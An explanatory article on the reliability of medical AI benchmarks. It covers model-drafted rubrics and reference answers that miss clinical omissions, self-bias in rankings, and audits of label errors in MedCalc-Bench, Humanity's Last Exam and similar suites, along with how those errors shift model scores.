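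*Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* used the records of 100 patients admitted to a Boston hospital. Clinicians ordered an average of 1.41 imaging studies per patient, Llama 3 ordered 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 ordered 1.83. Claude probably did order more than the clinicians, although the paper describes the numbers as similar, because the 95% confidence intervals for the clinicians (1.28 to 1.53) and Claude (1.60 to 2.06) don't overlap. The extra scans were not necessarily a mistake, because Claude also scored higher than the clinicians for accuracy.

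If a reference answer lists every test and precaution, each one can become a rubric point that a sensible, brief reply misses. Models can easily write such lists, while doctors usually write short notes, spread tests over several visits and leave out those unlikely to help. The primary care physicians in the Gemini study followed the guidance in only 50.5% of cases without AI help, mainly because they left things out. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, which partly explains the low figure, but Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that marking against detailed criteria may reward checklist-style answers.

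The physicians changed value labels in the ethical dilemmas, which suggests that models can also disagree with clinicians about what is at stake in a case.

### An omission that nobody marks

Models and clinicians often disagree about what an answer is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether replies to patients' questions were complete, then compared the models' reasons with clinicians' notes and criteria. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the reply didn't warn her against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The model faulted the reply for not listing signs that she should stop exercising and not mentioning conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

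When a model and the clinicians both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their reasons had nothing in common. When a model passed a reply that clinicians considered incomplete, its response gave no sign of the gap 49% to 77% of the time, depending on the marking method. GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The models were judging replies rather than drafting them, but a model that judges omissions differently from clinicians will probably also leave out different things when it writes. Asking a second model to look for omissions may not help much.

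The following example, which is invented, shows how an omission can get through. A drafting model receives only the passage from NICE's 2018 heart-failure guideline about blood tests. It writes this question: "A 67-year-old woman is about to start an ACE inhibitor for heart failure. What should her doctor check, and when?" The reference answer is to measure kidney function, sodium and potassium before the first dose and again one to two weeks later. The model turns this into three rubric points:

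- checks kidney function before the first dose (+4)
- checks sodium and potassium before the first dose (+4)
- repeats the tests after one to two weeks (+2)

The model-written answer doesn't mention asking whether the patient has ever had angioedema, which would make the drug unsafe for her. A tested model from the same family also leaves this out. One clinician's answer includes the question and all the blood tests. Another clinician asks about angioedema and orders the first set of tests, but doesn't mention repeating them.

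| Reply | Score on the drafted rubric | Score with a fourth point for angioedema (+5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Clinician, full answer | 10/10 = 1.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Clinician, brief answer | 8/10 = 0.80 | 13/15 = 0.87 |

Under the model-drafted rubric, the first clinician gets no credit for the most important question on her list, and the second clinician scores below a model that never asked that question. This is one way self-bias can enter a ranking even when the answer key contains no false statements.

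Suppose a reviewer checks the draft line by line. The passage includes kidney function, sodium, potassium and the interval. The quotations match, each rubric point can be traced fully to the passage, and a second model comparing the answer with the passage would find nothing unsupported. The reviewer approves the item, having made every check correctly. To catch the omission, she would have to ask what she would do before prescribing the drug, and then look for it in the answer.

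Clinicians may agree with each other more when they check a model's text line by line than when they check a clinician's. For *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians compared each claim in summaries of patients' records with the records themselves. Their agreement was 88.5% for claims from model-written summaries and 73.3% for claims from human-written ones. These figures cover only claims that appear in the summaries, so a builder can't use them to judge what the summaries leave out.

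### Clinicians' and a model's rubrics for 823 encounters

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* compares clinicians' rubrics with a model's for the same medical cases. It tests Hyperscribe, a program from the medical-records company Canvas Medical that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients, and 87 were synthetic. Each case had a transcript and background from the patient's record, usually including the existing note.

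Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a set of weighted criteria, typically five, each starting with "Reward for". One had to cover completeness, and another had to reward notes that didn't repeat what was already in the chart. A model judged how well a note satisfied each criterion, from 0 to 1, and

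score = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) / (sum of weights)

Each rubric then had to reproduce its author's choice of best and worst notes. The scoring model marked each of the two notes three times, and the rubric passed if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. For example, if the best note scored 82, 85 and 88, all three of the worst note's scores had to be below 82. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646 of those, two per case.

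With these rubrics, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 points. A large gap was likely because the clinicians had seen both notes before writing their criteria, and the test excluded rubrics that couldn't separate the two. One reviewer described trying to separate the notes as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric of four to six criteria per case, using the same transcript and patient record. Its rubrics did not have to pass the best-above-worst test, and how many would have passed is unknown. The comparison was therefore between unfiltered model rubrics and clinicians' rubrics that had all passed this strict test, which may have put the model at a disadvantage.

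Seven successive versions of Hyperscribe each produced ten notes per case, and each rubric ranked the ten. The study measured how similar two rankings were with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten notes form 45 pairs. If two rubrics put 32 pairs in the same order and 13 in the opposite order, tau is (32 − 13)/45, or 0.42. The table gives the median for each version.

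| Hyperscribe version | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. About two-thirds of the change in the gap came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. Their average agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.41, while agreement between o3 and the clinicians rose from 0.38 to 0.44. By then the notes were much better, with median scores of about 95 instead of 84, so there were smaller differences in quality to rank.

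The paper attributes the rise to better model rubrics, but its cost section indicates that o3 wrote only one rubric per case and that the study used it for all seven versions. If so, better rubrics can't explain the rise, and the notes must have changed in a way that brought the rankings closer together. The clinicians' criteria may not have been entirely their own, because the study let them start from a pre-filled rubric.

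The biggest limit on these results is that o3 was prompted to judge how faithfully a note recorded the consultation, and everything it needed was in the transcript and the chart. If the doctor never asked about angioedema, a faithful note won't mention it, and no rubric should reward a note that does. But a rubric for treatment advice has to include things nobody has said yet, and the omission in the ACE inhibitor example was of this kind. The paper also warns that two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different qualities. Canvas Medical funded the study and employs or contracts several of its authors.

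### Whose reference answers help a model judge more?

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters who writes the reference answer, using 438 general instructions, such as summarising a text or extracting facts from it. People compared 1,752 pairs of model answers without seeing a reference. Four model judges then compared the same pairs, with and without a human-written reference.

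When the prompt included the human-written answer, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest judge did slightly worse, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra text. Lyu and colleagues then replaced the human-written answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and all four judges agreed with people less than with the human-written ones.

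Simple measures of text similarity showed the reverse. Both ROUGE, which counts shared sequences of words, and a comparison of embeddings matched people's judgments more often when the reference came from GPT-4 Turbo. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to style, since models' texts resemble one another more than they resemble human writing. A builder who relied on such a measure might conclude that model-written references are better, but the measure would probably give a lower score to a clinician who gave the same advice in her own words.

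The gains from human-written references were small, and the judge models are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with medical reference answers. The closest later study, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), concerns rubrics and isn't medical. It had models choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using either their own rubrics or ones written by people who hadn't seen the answers. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54.6% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.9% with the human ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 60.4% and 82.5%.

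Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Three of the methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per question on average, while people mostly wrote four to six. One question, about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rewarded assuming 3% and calculating the savings. The medical equivalent would be a rubric that rewards stating a dose confidently when the right response is to ask about kidney function first.

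Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. When checked against human judgements, its automated method of writing rubrics for research questions did significantly better than either human-written rubrics or ones a model wrote from memory. A model's rubrics therefore need not be worse, and how a builder produces them may matter a good deal.

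### Rewriting the answers

The most thorough remedy is to have experts rewrite the drafts. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 3,000 questions about disasters such as floods, earthquakes and epidemics. Models drafted the questions from source passages, and five researchers in disaster management revised them.

| Part of the item | Share of drafts rewritten |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 30% |
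| Multiple-choice questions | 35% |
| Wrong options | 45% |
| Open-ended reference answers | 80–100% |

The last figure is not an error rate, because the team's policy was to rewrite the reference answers even when no facts were missing, to remove the model's habits and any unsupported content. The team found that about 20% to 25% of open-ended answers lacked some of the facts they needed. For 200 of the 1,000 open-ended questions, the researchers also split the reference answer into separate facts by hand, and a second person checked the result.

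The published examples show that rewriting can lose content as well as add it. One question is about how a cattle disease affects households and national economies. The draft answer, written in childish language, was that farmers lose a lot of money and the country's economy suffers. The expert's version reads much better and adds problems with livestock production, but it no longer includes anything specific about the national economy. A model that copied the draft's second point would get no credit for it. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the rewriting took or how it changed the scores of the 20 models they tested, so the value of the rewriting is hard to judge.

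Having physicians write answers from scratch would be expensive. The *K-QA* physicians took about two hours per answer, so 1,000 answers would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $200,000 at $100 an hour. Starting from a draft should be faster, but it brings back anchoring, because an expert who rewrites every sentence can still keep the draft's choice of facts and miss what it left out.

A cheaper option is to have clinicians answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the drafts, and count how often their answers contain something important that the drafts lack. If this happened in 20 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the whole suite would run from about 13% to 29%, which is precise enough to decide whether to rewrite the rest. Someone would have to sort the differences before counting them, because a point found only in the clinician's answer may be a matter of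 taste. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, recommends the same precaution for rubrics, which is to treat the expert's version as a reference rather than the only right answer, and to classify each deviation before counting it as a fault. It also describes it as an open question whether expert review can close the gap at an acceptable cost, so it proposes testing generated rubrics before and after experts revise them.

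## What do the remaining errors do to scores?

Reviewers miss some faulty items, and those items count towards every model's score. In the earlier example, 7.3% of the finished suite was faulty. The effect on a model's score depends on that share and on how often the model's answers match the faulty answer keys.

### When errors change a ranking

Let r be the share of faulty items, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the share of faulty items on which the model's answer matches the stored one. Sound items contribute (1 − r)a to the score and faulty items contribute rb, so

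observed accuracy = (1 − r)a + rb

The table applies this to three invented models, with r at 7.3%.

| Model | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Matches with faulty keys (b) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 84.2% |
| B | 88% | 10% | 82.3% |
| C | 88% | 60% | 86.0% |

Model A scores 0.927 × 0.90 + 0.073 × 0.10 = 84.2%, almost six points below its 90% accuracy on sound items. Model B loses about as much and stays just behind A. When models match faulty keys equally often, the errors lower all the scores and slightly narrow the gaps without changing the order.

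Model C is no better than B on sound items, yet it comes first because it repeats most of the suite's mistakes. This could happen if C had drafted the suite, which is one way self-bias arises. In general, a weaker model overtakes a stronger one if its deficit on sound items is smaller than r / (1 − r) times its lead in b. C's lead of 50 points would make up for a deficit of up to 3.9 points, or up to 18.5 points if 27% of the items were faulty.

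The formula also implies that a model can score above 1 − r only by matching some faulty keys. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents were wrong. If wrong labels are as common in the test set as in the whole collection, a model that scores 98.8% must reproduce nearly nine-tenths of those in the test set. Models can learn such mistakes by training on other documents from the same collection, so the same could happen with medical suites that come with a training set.

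In one medical example, the models' losses were roughly equal. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys of 612 exam questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, accepted 125 of its 136 objections. Removing those 125 questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one DeepSeek model moved ahead of another it had been tied with. Some of the rise would have occurred even if the keys were right, because the audit concentrated on questions that models had missed, and removing those raises scores.

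Faulty labels can also distort comparisons between people working with and without AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled 50 medical images, and AI help appeared to clearly improve their accuracy when their answers were scored against the original labels. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the scoring used an independent radiologist's standard. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference, because one of the corrected analyses kept only 27 images.

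### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

The most detailed study of errors in a model-assisted medical suite is the audit of MedCalc-Bench by Ye and colleagues, first released in December 2025 and later revised. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read a patient's case and calculate a clinical score, such as one for kidney function or stroke risk. To make the answer key, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values from each case, and the researchers wrote a short program for each of 55 calculators to compute the answers from those values. The original team manually reviewed the 1,047 test cases before the audit.

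In the first of three phases, Ye and colleagues gave five copies of a Gemini model each test case with its stored answer and explanation. They counted an answer as a likely error if at least four copies called it suspicious. This flagged 279 cases (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team read seven of these cases and agreed with the model's criticisms in all seven. This is weak support because seven cases are few and the physician had already seen the criticisms.

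The second phase removed this source of anchoring. Five copies of the model recalculated each answer from the patient's case and the question alone, using web search and a tool for running code. They could also reply that the answer was unknown. In 887 cases, enough copies agreed for their result to become the new label. The new number differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 of these cases, and in another 66 the new label was that the score could not be determined. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test.

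In the third phase, physicians recalculated 50 of the 286 disputed cases without seeing the stored answer. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 84%) and with the old one in ten (20%, 11% to 33%). Neither label matched their answer in at least three cases. When a physician's answer showed that the model had misapplied a scoring rule, the team also corrected other labels that depended on that rule.

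Ye and colleagues drew the 50 cases from those where the old and new labels disagreed, so the old labels must be right far more than 20% of the time across the whole suite. Only one physician calculated each case, and physicians can make arithmetic mistakes or read the same history differently.

The estimate that "at least" 27% of the labels are wrong is also slightly too firm. In the physicians' sample, the old label was right in a fifth of the disputed cases. If the same is true of all 286 disputed cases, about 57 of them were not errors and the figure falls to 22%. It would return to 27% if the old label was wrong in 57 of the 160 cases that have no new label. This is plausible because the copies of the model could not agree on these cases, but nobody has checked them.

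All the auditing agents were copies of one model with similar instructions. Their agreement shows that the model answers consistently, but if it misapplies a scoring rule, all five copies will probably make the same mistake. The close match between the first two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) is weak confirmation for the same reason. Using two different models doesn't guarantee a thorough audit either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition tests, a pair of model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in one set of images, and nearly all of those in another.

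### Three ways the labels went wrong

Some labels were wrong because GPT-4 had extracted the wrong value. One question asked for an albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood adjusted for the protein albumin. GPT-4 mistook the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, although no one could have an albumin level that high. The stored answer was −2.75. The case doesn't give an albumin level, so the right answer is that the corrected gap cannot be determined.

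Other labels were wrong because of errors in the programs. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice. An error like this can affect every case that uses the program, even if GPT-4 extracted all the values correctly. People wrote these programs, so errors in a suite that a model helped build don't necessarily come from the model.

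The third kind of error was a question that didn't suit the patient. One asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The stored answer, 139.392, follows from the formula but has no clinical meaning.

Physicians' comments on the 50 cases also showed that some questions have several defensible answers. Many cases describe weeks or months of illness without stating whether the score should reflect the patient's condition on admission, at its worst or at discharge. The rules can also change. Under older US guidance, 80 mg of methadone a day is multiplied by 12 to give an equivalent morphine dose of 960 mg. Under current guidance, the factor is 4.7 and the result is 376 mg. Some US states still appear to use the older rule.

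### What the wrong labels did to scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 cases with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. The label changed in about 32% of these cases, so on those cases the models must have matched the new label roughly 50 to 70 percentage points more often than the old one.

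Correcting the labels changed the four models' scores by different amounts. The changes varied by about seven points, which is as large as the whole spread of scores under the old labels, so a ranking based on those labels would have been unreliable. The new scores may be somewhat too high, though. A model with search and code tools produced most of the new labels, and the tested models, which had the same kinds of tools, may have repeated some of its mistakes.

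Wrong labels can also harm models trained on them. Ye and colleagues took two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and trained both by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%.

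The 13.5-point difference (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6) is probably less certain than the interval suggests. The interval seems to reflect variation between saved versions of the two models, but using only 50 cases adds much more uncertainty. The two sets of labels also differed on these 50 cases, so the choice of labels should matter most there. On the full 887 cases the advantage was 8.7 points, although that comparison used the new labels as the answer key. On three other question sets, including medical licensing questions, the advantage averaged about one point.

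### What later versions fixed

MedCalc-Bench's developers began releasing revised versions in November 2025, and a separate edition called MedCalc-Bench Verified followed in December. By Ye and colleagues' count, version 1.2 had replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. The short release notes did not explain how the labels were verified.

Scores can differ widely between versions. When Ye and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% without naming the version it used. A reader who compared that figure with the version 1.2 result could see a 26-point gap between two runs of the same model. The rise between versions doesn't measure the effect of corrected labels alone, because most of the patients changed too.

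Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reports more than 20 remaining errors in the calculator programs of the later editions. In the program for the Charlson index, which rates the burden of long-term illness, a misspelt variable name meant that patients got no points for liver disease. Some of the reported errors are rule changes rather than mistakes, such as replacing the MELD-Na liver score with its successor, MELD 3.0.

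Krohn-Grimberghe also examined why models failed cases in the Verified test set of 1,100. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, failed 198 of them even with the calculator's rules in its prompt, and GPT-5.2 failed 58 of those 198. Faults in the suite explained 19 of the 58, including ten from a single mismatch in the program for APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive-care patients. Another ten cases were too ambiguous to settle.

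Those 19 cases are only 1.7% of the test, but this method misses any faulty key that at least one model matches. The prompt may also have hidden some faults, because its rules came from the suite's own code. A model that followed a mistaken rule could reach the same mistaken answer as the key and score a point. In the formula, giving a model the rules can raise b as well as a.

By October 2026, the Verified edition had reached version 1.0.7. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of version 1.0 because of the known errors, and describes revised labels, calculator specifications and reference programs for all 55 calculators. The paper does not compare the changes with Krohn-Grimberghe's list or estimate how many labels are still wrong, so it is unclear how many of the errors reported in March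 remain.

At least one stored answer in version 1.0.7 is open to dispute. It concerns a 47-year-old man with chest pain, diabetes and high blood pressure who takes atorvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol. The stored HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem, is 5 because it includes high cholesterol as a third risk factor. The system built by Zhong and colleagues answered 4, which they class as an error. But doctors often prescribe statins to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is not high, so the prescription alone doesn't show that he has high cholesterol.

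### Errors in a test written by experts

Experts also write many faulty questions when the material is difficult. Specialists wrote the 2,500 very hard questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers mathematics, science, medicine and other subjects. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had subject experts check every question and used models' attempts at the same questions as a further check. Two teams then independently proposed repairs, and a third group of experts made the final decision.

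Experts judged 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They repaired more questions than had wrong answer keys, because some had a mistake only in the explanation of the answer, which normal scoring ignores. In one medical question, the key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brainstem. The experts corrected it to the midbrain, where the oculomotor nerve begins.

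The table gives the scores of the three leading models on the text-only questions. "Repaired questions" are those in which the question or the answer was changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
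| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

Scores for the seven models with published results rose by 8 to 12 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. The revision broke a tie on the full set but otherwise left the order unchanged. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. A developer who looked only at questions of this kind would have been wrong about which model was best.

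Dividing the gain on the full set by the gain on the repaired questions gives a rough estimate of the share of questions that were faulty, assuming only those questions changed. The estimate is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. Two models also have identical original scores in both columns, so the published results may contain a few mistakes. A share of about a quarter is close to the estimate for MedCalc-Bench, but the exam was meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge, where answers are much harder to check than those of an ordinary clinical calculation.

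After the repairs, all seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the full set. The full set may still contain wrong keys among its uncertain questions, which would explain some of the difference. The new keys may also lean towards answers that models tend to give, because models made suggestions during the repair. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, but the models' suggestions may have swayed them.

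### Keeping a suite accurate

A suite needs a version number that changes whenever an item changes, a copy of each old version, and a list of corrections. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about long documents, includes a record of every correction and the original file for comparison. It also lists about 95 entries on which a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong. Publishing these entries shows readers which answers are in doubt and lets other people investigate them.

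The version history should also record who checked what. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a suite of 400 questions about hospital records, began with model-written answers that no physician had reviewed. Its second version changed 54 answers, so the other 346 behind the published results are still the model's originals. The correction file lists only 53 changes because the builders made one more at the end. Comparing the two versions with a program would catch this kind of gap. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests medical physics calculations, lists the corrections in its version 1.1 and states that no independent expert has reviewed its reference answers yet.

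When a builder corrects only an answer key, a program can usually re-mark the saved replies. If the question changes, the models have to answer it again. Subtracting an estimated effect for each fault is unreliable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found that correcting labels raised accuracy and removing duplicate documents lowered it, but the combined effect was not the sum of the two. Published comparisons should therefore use one version of the test and one marking program throughout.

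Suites of clinical calculations also need "cannot be determined" as a possible answer. Without it, a model loses the point for replying that an albumin level is missing, but may gain it by inventing a value. The instructions to the model must include this option, and the suite should contain enough answerable cases that a model can't do well by refusing often. A model that refused every question in Ye and colleagues' relabelled test would score only 7.4%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "cannot be determined".

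The heart-failure item stayed valid because its question named a date. A methadone question can likewise keep the older conversion if it names the guidance and its year. A question should also specify the point in the patient's care, for example by asking for the score at admission, because the source's date doesn't determine which of three creatinine readings to use.

A builder who wants to publish an error estimate has to check a random sample, including items that every model answered correctly, because errors are more common where models and the key disagree. In the exam audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, no model matched the key on 94 questions where at least eight of the twelve models chose the same other option, and the audit upheld an objection to the key on 59 of them. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* also came from questions that one system had answered confidently but got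 wrong according to the key, and its builders acknowledge that the overall error rate is still unknown.

Suppose clinicians check 200 random items and find faults in 14. The estimated error rate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. Publishing these figures lets readers judge how far off a score could be. If the true rate is 7.3% and a model scores 84.2%, its accuracy on sound items is between 83.0% and 90.8%, depending on how often it matched the faulty keys. The 14 faulty items would give a first estimate of how often it did, but a precise estimate would need many more.
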